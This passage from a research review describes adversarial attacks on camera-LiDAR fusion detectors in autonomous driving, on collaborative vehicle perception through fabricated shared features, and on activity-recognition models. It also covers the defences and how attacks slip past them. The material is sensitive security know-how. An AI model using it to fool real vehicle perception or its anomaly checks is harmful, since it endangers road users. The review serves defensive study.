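Cao and colleagues attacked the detectors in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that use hand-written rules to combine predictions in late fusion. These rules have no useful gradient, so they minimised the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. No combining rule can recover an object that neither detector reports, so this measure gives a lower bound on the attack's success against any particular rule.

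They tested two LiDAR networks and two camera networks in all four combinations, with full knowledge of the models. The objects were a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. For each object, they chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the normal version, and placed the altered one seven metres ahead. Neither detector found the altered cone or bench in any scene, and both missed the altered toy car in 91–97% of scenes, depending on the combination.

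These results used a budget of 2 centimetres. For the cone and the two newest Apollo networks, the success rate was still 93% at 1 centimetre and 76% at half a centimetre. Random changes of about the same overall size as the 2-centimetre attack worked in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary wear would rarely have this effect.

The strength of the search mattered even more. LiDAR networks often count the points in each cell of a grid, and moving a point slightly doesn't change the counts unless it crosses into another cell, so an optimiser has almost no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced the counts with a smooth approximation. When they instead used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, it succeeded in 9% of scenes even with twice as many attempts. The same late-fusion systems would have looked highly robust if they had been tested only with this weaker search.

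Evidence from physical tests is thinner than the digital results.

| Test | Sensors | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital insertion into KITTI scenes | Camera and LiDAR | Detected in every scene, by selection | Both detectors miss it in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size cube on a real road | LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale cone in a laboratory | Camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Both detectors miss it at 18 of 20 positions |
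| Apollo in a driving simulator | Simulated camera and LiDAR | No collisions | Collision in all 100 runs |

Cao and colleagues lost access to their test vehicle partway through the project, so their full-size test covers only the LiDAR and uses an older Apollo network. Their two-sensor test used a cone at less than one sixth of its real size on a paper road, with a phone as the camera. The shape clearly still works when it is 3D-printed and sensed by real hardware, but they did not show a full-size object evading detection by both sensors on a moving car.

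The attack also depends less on exact knowledge of the target than its white-box design implies. Toy cars designed for one combination of networks fooled the others about 75% of the time on average. But the four combinations share components, so some of these transfers had to fool only one unfamiliar network.

### When image features spread into 3D

Tu and colleagues attacked MMF, a mid-fusion detector that projects image features into 3D and merges them with LiDAR features. The attack places an object on a vehicle's roof to hide that vehicle or make the model detect vehicles that don't exist. The same object has to work on every vehicle in a dataset, which is harder than fitting a new one to each scene. They ran all the tests in simulation, using KITTI and a larger private dataset called XENITH.

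To find the weaker branch, Tu and colleagues optimised the object against the image branch, the LiDAR branch or both. They also attacked a LiDAR-only detector for comparison. The table gives the percentage of previously detected vehicles that the model missed under attack and the percentage of attacks that added at least one false object.

| Detector | Branch targeted | KITTI: missed | KITTI: false object | XENITH: missed | XENITH: false object |
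|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9 | 4.8 | 23.8 | 10.7 |
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8.0 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Image | 26.1 | 3.4 | 42.8 | 10.8 |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.8 | 4.4 | 43.2 | 11.8 |

Adding a camera greatly reduced the share of vehicles missed because of objects designed to fool LiDAR, from 31.9% to 8.0% on KITTI. Against objects designed to fool both sensors, the camera did not help on KITTI, where the fused model missed 32.8% of vehicles, and it raised misses on XENITH from 23.8% to 43.2%. Tu and colleagues conclude that fusion made the model more vulnerable than LiDAR alone, but only the XENITH results clearly support this.

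They also conclude that corrupted image features caused most of the failures. On XENITH, an object optimised against the image branch alone did almost as much damage as one optimised against both branches. This is good evidence about MMF, with two qualifications. The object always appeared in both sensors' data, so the LiDAR branch never received clean input, even when the object was optimised only against the image branch. The attacker could also change both the object's shape and its colour, and in this experiment colour affected only the image. The image branch may have failed more often partly because the attacker had more ways to change its input.

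Some of the false objects appeared far from the altered vehicle, a problem specific to projecting image features into 3D. Tu and colleagues trace these objects to how the model assigns image features to LiDAR points. For each LiDAR point, the model calculates which pixel shows that spot and attaches the features found there. As in the frustum attack, points that are far apart on the road can share almost the same pixel.

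For example, take a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and two points at camera height. One is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, so it appears 70 pixels from the centre of the image. The other is 50 metres ahead and 5.1 metres to the side, so it appears 71.4 pixels from the centre. Although the points are about 40 metres apart, only 1.4 pixels separate them in the image, so an error of two pixels is enough to attach features from the nearby object to the distant point.

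Tu and colleagues give two reasons for such errors. First, a feature in an image network depends on a patch of surrounding pixels, so the altered object affects features beyond its own outline. Second, the sensors record at different moments, because a camera captures the whole image at once while a rotating LiDAR takes time to complete a sweep. The car moves in between, so the calculated pixel is slightly wrong for many of the points.

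This helps explain why training on attacked examples reduced missed vehicles more than false objects. The best defence Tu and colleagues tried cut missed vehicles on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%, but attacks that added false objects fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Training can make image features harder to corrupt, but it doesn't correct the link between a pixel and the wrong LiDAR point. Late fusion avoids this error because it never attaches image features to LiDAR points.

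### Which sensor does the damage, and do past frames help?

In the most recent study, *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three bird's-eye-view detectors from recognising a traffic cone. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction are mid-fusion models, while BEVFormer uses only cameras. Cui and colleagues digitally inserted the cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised a version for each detector. They altered the cone's colours and shape for the fusion models, but only its colours for BEVFormer.

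The experiment used 919 placements of the cone in 436 scenes, mostly to design the attack. The results come from 181 test placements in 86 scenes. Out of 450 candidates, these were the placements where all three detectors recognised the normal cone with a score of at least 0.3. Cui and colleagues counted the cone as hidden when its score fell below that threshold.

They then swapped the data from one sensor at a time, so a detector could receive an image of the altered cone with LiDAR points from the normal one, or the reverse. This isolates each sensor's effect more cleanly than Tu and colleagues' test, because the other sensor's data really are unaltered.

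| Data the detector received | BEVFusion: mean score | BEVFusion: cone hidden | DeepInteraction: mean score | DeepInteraction: cone hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image, normal LiDAR | 0.443 | – | 0.543 | – |
| Altered image, normal LiDAR | 0.372 | 24% | 0.049 | 100% |
| Normal image, altered LiDAR | 0.241 | 64% | 0.366 | 28% |
| Altered image, altered LiDAR | 0.180 | 82% | 0.017 | 100% |

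Attacking the camera alone made DeepInteraction fail completely, so an attacker would not need to reach the LiDAR. BEVFusion was more vulnerable through the LiDAR than through the camera, and the attack worked best when both sensors recorded the altered cone. Image features were the main weakness in MMF and DeepInteraction but not in BEVFusion. All three models use mid fusion, so the fusion point alone doesn't determine which sensor is more vulnerable.

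The limit on colour changes was five times larger for the two fusion models, DeepInteraction and BEVFusion, than for BEVFormer. When Cui and colleagues applied the smaller limit to all three models and changed only the colours, the cone's score fell by 87% for BEVFormer, 76% for DeepInteraction and 15% for BEVFusion. LiDAR data protected BEVFusion well against this attack but barely protected DeepInteraction.

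All three models also use past data. BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones, and DeepInteraction combines it with ten. BEVFormer updates a memory of the scene from a sequence of camera frames, 17 to 22 in these tests. Past frames also provide redundancy because an object obscured in one frame may be clear in another, but an altered cone that stays on the road is altered in every frame.

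Earlier images of the normal cone helped BEVFormer, but usually not enough to save the detection. When the altered cone appeared only in the current image, the model's mean score was 0.239 and the attack hid the cone in 71% of placements. When the altered cone appeared in the earlier images too, the score fell to 0.103 and the attack hid the cone in 86% of placements. A car approaching a real object of this kind would have no earlier images of it in its normal form.

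Including past LiDAR sweeps mainly raised BEVFusion's confidence score for the normal cone. The score was 0.327 when the cone appeared only in the current sweep, and 0.443 when Cui and colleagues also simulated it in the earlier sweeps, from the car's position at each moment. The altered cone scored about the same either way, at 0.191 and 0.180, so the attack removed the gain from repeated sweeps. An experiment that leaves out the earlier sweeps would underestimate how much the attack lowers the score.

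These tests were entirely digital and white-box, and the attack worked less well from some positions. In a separate test of cones trained to work from several angles, BEVFormer's mean score was 0.068 at the training distance of 6.5 metres but 0.596 at 10 metres, so it would probably recognise the cone before the car got close.

### How much research covers fusion?

Few studies have attacked more than one sensor. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, and only seven of them attack fusion systems. The review's table lists four of the seven as altering more than one sensor. Three of those four concern object detection, including the studies by Cao and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues, and the fourth concerns how a vehicle estimates its own position. Only 15 of the 48 studies include any real-world testing.

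Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the expensive equipment and precise timing that coordinated attacks need. They also blame a common assumption that fusion is secure because it is redundant. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding another, without testing whether the combination would resist the attack.

As an example, Khan and colleagues propose attacking a camera and a LiDAR with two separate signals to create a false pedestrian. Unlike a single object, separate signals don't align automatically. A car travelling at 54 km/h moves 0.75 metres in 50 milliseconds, so even a short delay between the signals would put the pedestrian in two places.

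Khan and colleagues simulated the result of attacking both the camera and the LiDAR, without producing either false signal physically. They pasted a picture of a real pedestrian into a KITTI image, added a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same location and ran the PointPillars detector on the data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, while a real car in the scene scored 0.43. They conclude that a fusion system is highly likely to accept a false object that appears consistently in both sensors.

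The simulation only weakly supports that conclusion. Khan and colleagues report one representative scene and no success rate, and they don't test the false image or the false points alone. They call PointPillars a fusion model, but elsewhere they list it as a LiDAR algorithm, and they don't describe adding a camera branch. If it received only LiDAR points, the pasted image had no effect, and the test shows only that realistic false points can fool a LiDAR detector.

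The result would be unsurprising even with a true fusion model, because a good detector should report a pedestrian if both sensors record what looks like one in the same place. The simulation skips the difficult part of the attack, which is making real sensors record such data. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out sunlight, camera filters and the timing of LiDAR pulses, and they don't claim that the attack would work on the road.

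### Do separate votes still help?

Late fusion still offers some protection against a joint attack if one sensor is hard to fool. Suppose an altered object escapes the camera detector in 90% of frames and the LiDAR detector in 30%. If the system keeps anything that either detector reports, the object disappears only when both miss it, which can happen in at most 30% of frames, however closely the failures are linked. If each detector instead misses the object in 90% of frames, both miss it in at least 80%, and late fusion gives almost no protection. Cao and colleagues' results resemble this second case.

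Separate votes can also help when an attack weakens both sensors slightly. Suppose the camera and LiDAR detectors each score an obstacle 0.5 and report anything above 0.3. An attack that lowers each score by 0.15 leaves both at 0.35, so both still report the obstacle. In a mid-fusion model with the same starting score and threshold, the two losses may add up, lowering the score to 0.2 and hiding the obstacle. The losses nearly added up in BEVFusion, where the altered image lowered the mean score by 0.07, the altered LiDAR data by 0.20, and both together by 0.26.

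The advantage shifts from late to mid fusion if the attack pushes both detectors' scores just below their thresholds. Late fusion of finished detections then discards both pieces of weak evidence, while a mid-fusion model could combine them and still find the obstacle.

A third sensor that works on different physical principles, such as radar, could restore some independence among the sensors. An object that Cao and colleagues designed to evade cameras and LiDAR might not evade radar. But Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

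Researchers have not compared the fusion points directly under this threat. The closest comparison comes from Cui and colleagues, who adapted Cao and colleagues' method of changing only an object's shape. The original method succeeded at least 91% of the time against the late-fusion systems. The adapted version hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of placements and from BEVFusion in only 3%. These results don't show that mid fusion is safer, because Cao and colleagues fitted an object to each scene while Cui and colleagues needed one shape for every scene, and the datasets and detectors also differed. BEVFusion also failed in 60% of placements when Cui and colleagues used their own method of changing the shape.

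None of these studies attacked an early-fusion driving model with a physical object. Ma's gold-price study included a joint attack on early fusion, but its inputs had no physical link that the attack had to preserve. A fair test would optimise objects under the same limits against early, mid and late versions of one detector. The results for the late version would also need to show how often only one sensor missed the object, because a separate vote could have saved the detection in those cases.

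## What if the attacker alters intermediate features?

An attacker who alters a model's features directly bypasses the sensor and its encoder, for example by adding δ to the camera features g₁(x₁) instead of to the image.

Some attacks that researchers describe as attacks on features work differently. They change the input as usual, but choose the change by its effect on the features instead of on the final answer. If z* is the set of features the attacker wants and D measures the distance from it, the attacker tries to

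minimise D(g₁(x₁ + δ), z*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The budget here limits how much the attacker can change the image. The attacker finds the perturbation beforehand using a copy of the model and never has to modify the running model's features directly, so protecting the model's memory wouldn't prevent the attack.

### Aiming at features through the input

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this indirect approach to hide a car from BEVFormer, the camera-only detector that also appears in two of the driving studies above. BEVFormer converts images from six cameras into features on a single map of the ground. In a simulator, the researchers recorded each scene with and without the camouflaged car, then adjusted the camouflage pattern to shrink the difference between the two sets of features.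 If the difference reached zero, the later layers would receive the same features as if the car were absent.

The choice of features made a large difference. The table gives BEVFormer's average precision for the car for each way the researchers optimised the pattern.

| What the attack tried to change | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal paint) | 0.618 |
| Detection scores | 0.564 |
| Features from the image encoder | 0.392 |
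| Features inside the detection head | 0.471 |
| Bird's-eye-view features, whole map | 0.612 |
| Bird's-eye-view features, area around the car | 0.191 |

The attack failed when its loss covered the whole feature map, because the car affects only about 3% of the map and irrelevant differences elsewhere dominated the gradient. Limiting the loss to the area around the car fixed the problem.

The successful pattern also worked on models the researchers had not used to design it. Average precision fell from 0.721 to 0.285 for a smaller version of BEVFormer. For CVT, a model that marks which parts of the ground map contain vehicles, the overlap with the true areas fell from 0.609 to 0.307. Lyu and colleagues then printed the pattern and stuck it to a full-size Audi. BEVFormer missed the car in 49.6% of the cases where it had detected it in normal paint, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier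 camouflage. They did not test a random pattern on the real car, so an odd appearance alone may account for part of both figures. All the models use only cameras, so the results don't show whether LiDAR would have revealed the car.

### Why the budgets aren't comparable

A budget of 0.1 on the features isn't equivalent to a budget of 0.1 on the input, because an encoder can enlarge some changes and shrink others. Suppose an encoder takes two readings, a and b, and computes two features:

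u = 4a and v = 0.5b

Its Lipschitz constant is 4, so an input change of size 0.1 in the L₂ norm moves the features by at most 0.4. The table shows how far each kind of attack can lower the final score for two versions of the later layers.

| Final score | Input budget 0.1 | Feature budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| u + 10v | 0.64 | 1.00 |

In the first version, the input attack does more damage because the encoder multiplies any change to a by four. In the second, the score depends mostly on v. The encoder halves any change to b before it reaches v, but an attacker who changes v directly avoids this reduction. Which attack looks stronger therefore depends on the rest of the model, even though both budgets are 0.1.

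Multiplying the input budget by the Lipschitz constant doesn't make the two attacks equivalent either. The resulting feature budget of 0.4 covers every change that the input attack could cause, but also many that it couldn't, such as moving v by 0.4, which would take an input change of 0.8. A model that withstands every change within the feature budget therefore also withstands the input attack, but one that fails might still withstand the input attack.

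No input can produce certain combinations of features. Suppose the encoder also computes w = u + v. An attacker with direct access can set u = 1, v = 1 and w = 0. Each value may be ordinary by itself, so a range check would accept it, but no image or point cloud could produce all three together. The later layers never received such a combination in training, and their response may be very wrong.

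### When could an attacker write to features?

If a model runs on one computer, an attacker has to change the features in memory after the encoder produces them and before the fusion layers read them. Someone with that much control could usually change the final output instead, which would be simpler. The attack is more realistic when the encoders run on separate devices. For example, a camera unit might compute its own features and send them to a central computer. An attacker who controls the unit can then send any features they choose. Encrypting the connection would stop outsiders from changing the message, but a compromised unit would simply encrypt the false features.

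The best-studied case is collaborative perception, in which nearby vehicles send each other sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Many systems send features because these take less bandwidth than point clouds and preserve more information than detections. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), by Tu and colleagues, was the first to attack such a system through its shared features. A barely noticeable change to one vehicle's message could severely degrade another vehicle's detections, although the damage shrank as more honest vehicles took part. Attacks computed on a different model transferred poorly unless the attacker first aligned the two models' features. Image attacks differ because two models can take the same image as input, but may use their features in unrelated ways.

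### Sharing raw data, features or detections

Collaborative systems fuse data at the same three points as multi-sensor models. The table compares what an attacker who controls a participating vehicle can do at each point, drawing mainly on Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023).

| What vehicles share | Fusion point | What the sender can change | Knowledge the attack needs | What receivers can check |
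|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | Early | Positions of points | None to add an object; the ability to run the model to remove one | Laser angles, point density, whether objects block what lies behind them |
| Features | Mid | Any feature value | The model's parameters | Ranges of values, differences from other vehicles' features |
| Detections | Late | Boxes and their scores | None | Conflicts with other vehicles' boxes or with space known to be empty |

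An attacker needs the model's parameters, but this protects mid fusion less than it might appear to. A vehicle has to run the shared model to take part, so a dishonest vehicle usually has the parameters already.

Timing is a more serious obstacle, because the attacker must send false data before knowing what the victim's sensors will record in the same frame. Zhang, Jin and colleagues criticise the 2021 attack for assuming that the attacker has everyone's current data. In their own attacks, the attacker plans using the previous frame and has one LiDAR cycle, about 100 milliseconds, to finish.

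The early-fusion attack places a 3D model of an object in the scene and calculates where the attacker's real laser beams would have hit it. Each beam contributes only one point, so the false point cloud is physically plausible. The mid-fusion attack starts from a similar false point cloud, computes its features and improves them with one PGD step per frame. It changes only the features for a 5-by-5-metre area around the target and keeps each value within its normal range.

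They tested these attacks in simulated traffic with three to five cooperating vehicles, one of which was the attacker. The table gives the success rate for adding or removing an object at a chosen location, along with the change in average precision.

| Attack | Data altered | Goal | Success | Change in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack | Features | Add | 21.7% | −62.8% |
| 2021 attack | Features | Remove | 14.0% | −61.8% |
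| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | LiDAR points | Add | 86.0% | −0.4% |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | LiDAR points | Remove | 87.3% | −0.5% |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Features | Add | 90.0% | −2.0% |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Features | Remove | 99.3% | −3.9% |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Detections | Add | 98.7% | 0 |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Detections | Remove | 0.3% | 0 |

The 2021 attack tries to cause as many errors as possible anywhere in the scene, so it ruined average precision but seldom produced the particular error that the new test required. The targeted attacks produced that error more often and reduced average precision less, which makes them harder to notice from overall performance.

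Early and mid fusion were both highly vulnerable. The gap between them is weak evidence of which is safer, because only the early-fusion attack was constrained by the physics of a laser scanner.

With late fusion, adding an object was trivial, since the sender only had to report a false box. Trying to hide a real object by leaving out its box almost never worked, presumably because other vehicles still reported the object. But this was a very simple attack. In a later study, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) describe another way to remove a correct box. Late-fusion systems commonly merge duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes, so a dishonest sender can report a slightly shifted box with a high score and make the system discard the correct one. They call this attack trivial but don't measure it.

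The 2023 team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at a test track and replayed the data through collaborative perception. The team's attacks led to collisions and hard braking in Baidu Apollo's driving software.

In a defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, each vehicle also sends a map of the ground that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for conflicts between these maps, then compares the combined map with its final detections. A car detected where another vehicle has marked the ground as free is suspicious, as is an occupied patch of road with no detection. Because the check examines the final detections, it works whether vehicles share points, features or boxes.

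The check detected 80–85% of the attacks that added objects, but only 38–43% of those that removed objects from point clouds or features. False alarm rates were between 2.0% and 5.6%. The abstract gives a higher overall detection rate, 91.5%. The check also needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the affected area, because otherwise there is no observation to contradict a false object there.

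### Moving a real car by half a metre

Checks of this kind look for large contradictions, so Zhang, Zhang and Mao tried a much smaller change. Their attack makes a real car appear slightly to one side of its true position. The false and true boxes overlap heavily, so the vehicles' results conflict only over a narrow strip of road.

The attacker first simulates the LiDAR points that a car at the false position would produce from four imaginary viewpoints around it, then runs them through the encoder. The resulting features are of ordinary size and are often overridden by those from honest vehicles, which still place the car at its real position. The attacker therefore multiplies the false features by 2 or 3. Finally, a small trained network adjusts them using only information that the attacker has at that moment.

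The next table gives results for three mid-fusion models on simulated data, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack counts as successful if the intersection over union between the detected box and the attacker's chosen box is more than 0.5. The last three columns give the share of attacks that each defence detected when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

| Version of the attack | Success | Detected by free-space maps | Detected by comparing whole feature maps | Detected by comparing features around each object |
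|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier PGD method | 9–15% | 18–24% | 4–5% | 5–6% |
| Simulated features | 42–68% | 14–22% | 4–6% | 9–15% |
| The same, multiplied | 59–90% | 35–48% | 5–8% | 82–95% |
| Multiplied and adjusted | 75–94% | 47–73% | 7–10% | 96–99% |

Some of these successes would have occurred without an attack, because a box shifted by only half a metre still overlaps the true one by more than half. The PGD method barely changed the average overlap but succeeded 9–15% of the time, so the rate without an attack may be close to that. The other versions succeeded far more often.

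The second and third rows compare attacks that use features of ordinary size with attacks that multiply them. Features of ordinary size moved the car in 42–68% of cases and were hard to detect. Multiplying them raised the success rate but made most attacks easy to detect, as long as the defender compared the features around one object at a time.

Comparing whole feature maps was little better than guessing. Each map has about 140,000 locations, and the attack alters fewer than 0.3% of them, so averaging over the whole map hides the change. Lyu and colleagues had the same difficulty when designing their attack if they used the whole ground map. They solved it by concentrating on the area around one car, as does the defence of Zhang, Zhang and Mao.

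A single half-metre error would rarely matter on the road, but an error repeated over several frames can look like the start of a lane change, which prediction software then extends into the future. The researchers limited each shift to 0.5 metres and applied the attack over three frames. They counted an outcome as dangerous if the software predicted that the two cars would come within 3 metres of each other.

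When the attacker had full knowledge of the prediction model, the attack produced a dangerous prediction in 25–46% of simulated scenarios but only 11% of scenarios from real recordings. When the victim used a prediction model unknown to the attacker, the rates were 38–50% in simulation and 9% on real recordings, so the headline figure of "up to 50%" comes from simulation. Free-space maps detected only 5–13% of these smaller attacks. The object-by-object comparison detected 58–84% in simulation and about half on real recordings.

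The researchers also let a simulated car react to the false data. It braked unnecessarily on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. In another test, a stopped car partly blocked the lane. The attack made it appear to be outside the lane, and the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. There were few runs, and only two vehicles shared data, the victim and the attacker. A third, honest vehicle might have weakened the attack, although in the single-frame tests more honest vehicles reduced its effect only slightly.

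Transfer was also much easier than in 2021. In a system called HEAL, vehicles with different encoders convert their features into a common form before sharing them. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a victim with a different encoder and 73.3% against one with the same encoder. This conversion also aligns the attacker's features with the victim's, which the attacker would otherwise have to work out how to do.

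### Comparing senders with one another

Several defences try to identify dishonest senders and ignore their data. The simplest checks whether using other vehicles' data changes the result too much. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind called ROBOSAC. A vehicle first detects objects using only its own data, then adds features from a few randomly chosen vehicles and compares the two results. If they are similar enough, it accepts the joint result. Otherwise, it picks a new group.

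The number of attempts needed follows from simple probability. If a fraction η of the other vehicles is dishonest, the method estimates the chance that a group of s vehicles is entirely honest as (1 − η)ˢ. The chance of drawing at least one honest group in N attempts is then

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

If attackers control 20% of vehicles, 12 random draws of five vehicles give a 99% chance of finding at least one group with no attackers. If they control half, the same chance requires 146 draws, which is far too many for a car that has to react in a fraction of a second.

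The formula also overestimates the chance of finding an honest group when groups are small, because it treats each vehicle in a group as an independent draw. Suppose there are five other vehicles, one of them dishonest, and the victim wants to use four. Only one of the five possible groups is honest, so the chance of picking it is 20%, but the formula gives 41%. By the formula, nine attempts are enough to succeed 99% of the time, but they actually succeed 87% of the time.

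ROBOSAC requires the victim's own data to be clean, and its basic version also requires knowing the fraction of dishonest vehicles. Li, Fang and colleagues relax the second requirement by starting with all the vehicles and trying smaller groups when the results disagree. A deeper difficulty is that cooperation is supposed to change the result. A real pedestrian behind a parked van and a false one in the same place both appear only in the joint detections, so a threshold loose enough to accept the real pedestrian may also accept the false one.

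Testing many groups requires rerunning the fusion layers and detector for each one. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *CP-Guard+* by examining the features directly. They align each sender's features with the receiver's own, take the difference and use a trained classifier to label it as honest or malicious. Training pulls the two classes towards separate centres, because honest and malicious features are otherwise very similar. The method relies on the receiver's own features being clean and the training examples resembling future attacks. Changes in traffic and viewpoint also alter the features, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge can cause false alarms.

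In the third method, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, use the last accepted set of detections as the reference, so they don't have to assume that even the receiver's own features are reliable. They measure similarity as the number of matching boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes in the two frames. If two frames have ten boxes each and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. They found that similarity averaged around 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

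When the similarity drops, the method divides all the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's joint detections against the reference. It repeats this over many frames with different groups. If k vehicles are dishonest, the probability that a random group contains none of them is about 1/2ᵏ. So if a quarter of the checks succeed, two vehicles are probably dishonest. They are likely the ones that almost never belong to a successful group. The method needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and restored detection precision to 79.4–86.9% of its level before the attack.

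Each method depends on something that remains trustworthy.

| Method | Compared with | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Detections from the vehicle's own data | Own data are clean; attacks visibly change the detections |
| CP-Guard+ | The vehicle's own features | Own features are clean; attacks resemble the training examples |
| Bayesian method | Earlier detections | First frame is clean; the same vehicles attack throughout; attacks change the detections abruptly |

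The half-metre attack was designed to avoid abrupt changes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that ROBOSAC detected no more than 5% of their attacks. They didn't test the Bayesian method, but it would probably perform poorly too, because moving a 4-metre car half a metre along its length leaves an overlap of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. The car's boxes in consecutive frames would normally still match. A vehicle that attacked only occasionally would also pass some of the checks and might avoid exclusion.

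### From several vehicles to several sensors

Most of this evidence concerns LiDAR data from several vehicles, while a fused model on one machine combines different kinds of sensors in nearly the same place. Two vehicles that use the same LiDAR encoder produce features with the same meaning, so a receiver can subtract one set from the other. Camera and radar features usually don't match up this way. Even if both have 256 values for the same patch of road, the tenth camera value may be unrelated to the tenth radar value. Comparing them as CP-Guard+ does would first require a learned conversion between them, and the HEAL results suggest that such a conversion could also help an attacker.

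ROBOSAC can leave out a few of ten vehicles and still have plenty of data, but a machine with a camera and a LiDAR has only one sensor left if it leaves one out, and a fusion model may not work at all without one of its inputs. The two sensors also share most of their blind spots, so they can't provide the second viewpoint that makes free-space maps useful.

The Bayesian method's comparison with earlier detections transfers more easily because it doesn't depend on where the features came from, though it would still miss gradual changes. Checking features around individual objects should transfer too, since many camera-LiDAR models place both sensors' features on one ground map. When the sensors differ, a defender could compare the size of each sensor's features with what is normal for that sensor and kind of object. This might expose a camera unit that doubled its features to outweigh the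 LiDAR's.

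## How do models of human activity fare?

Fusion models that recognize human activity fail under attack about as badly as driving models do. Activity models take a few seconds of sensor data and classify the action, such as walking, sitting or drinking. The data can include video, depth images, skeleton data and readings from body-worn inertial units. Uses include health monitoring and surveillance.

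### What is a small change?

In a colour video, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by about 3% of its range, which is hard to see. The same budget allows a much more obvious change in a depth image. If the image covers a range of 4 metres, 8/255 of that is about 12.5 centimetres, enough to make a hand resting on a table appear well below the tabletop.

Skeletons are harder than images to change unnoticed. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* that an image has thousands of adjustable numbers while a skeleton usually has fewer than 100, so a viewer can easily notice a change to one joint. For example, moving a wrist 3 centimetres away from the elbow stretches a 25-centimetre forearm to 28. How long a change lasts also matters. If a joint jumps 1 centimetre out of place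 for a single frame, at 30 frames a second, its apparent acceleration changes by up to 18 m/s², nearly twice that of gravity. A 1-centimetre shift that lasts for the whole clip doesn't change the acceleration.

For this reason, the attack by Wang, He and colleagues has no fixed budget. It looks for the altered motion that minimises

0.4 · (classification loss) + 0.6 · (visible distortion)

The classification loss falls as the model moves away from the correct action. The visible distortion is

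0.7 · (change in bone lengths) + 0.3 · [0.6 · (change in positions) + 0.4 · (change in accelerations)]

with every change squared.

Accelerometer readings are limited by the continuity of the signal, the sensor's measuring range and the correlations between sensors on a moving body, according to *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed. An L∞ budget restricts only the size of the change to each reading, so it doesn't distinguish a realistic change from an unrealistic one of the same size. For example, if an attacker adds a steady 0.5 m/s² to one axis of a device at rest, the change could come from tilting the device by 3 degrees. If the change instead flips sign at every reading, 50 times a second, it looks like a vibration much faster than human movement.

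### Attacking video, skeletons or both

*Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that combine colour video with skeleton data. It uses two datasets, NTU RGB+D, which has 56,880 clips of 60 actions, and iMiGUE, which has 18,419 clips of 32 kinds of small gesture. One network processes the video and another processes the skeleton. The paper's text doesn't specify whether the last step joins features or predictions, so the fusion could be mid or late.

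The attacker had a budget of 8/255 for each input. Without an attack, the model was 88.09% accurate on NTU RGB+D and 62.37% on iMiGUE. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | Video attacked | Skeleton attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU RGB+D | FGSM | 50.48 | 66.42 | 22.12 |
| NTU RGB+D | PGD, 10 steps | 6.39 | 25.18 | 1.66 |
| NTU RGB+D | PGD, 20 steps | 2.09 | 11.84 | 0.15 |
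| iMiGUE | FGSM | 6.86 | 48.61 | 2.52 |
| iMiGUE | PGD, 10 steps | 0.35 | 19.94 | 0.24 |
| iMiGUE | PGD, 20 steps | 0.11 | 6.97 | 0.07 |

Accuracy fell most slowly when the attacker changed only the skeleton, and attacking both inputs did the most damage in every row. The one exception came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, another gradient-based method that Liu and colleagues tried. On iMiGUE, it left 0.26% accuracy when it changed both inputs and 0.20% when it changed only the video, a difference too small to matter.

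The clean input did little to keep the fused model accurate. On NTU RGB+D, a model that used only skeletons was 81.46% accurate, but the fused model was 2.09% accurate with clean skeletons and video altered by the stronger PGD attack. Here too, one input contained nearly enough information for the task, but ordinary training didn't teach the model to rely on it when the other was attacked.

### Are skeletons sturdier?

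Liu and colleagues found that skeleton data held up better than video under the same numerical budget, and they conclude that skeletons are more robust. But that budget lets an attacker alter far more values in a video. A 32-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 4.8 million values, while 25 joints over the same frames give 2,400.

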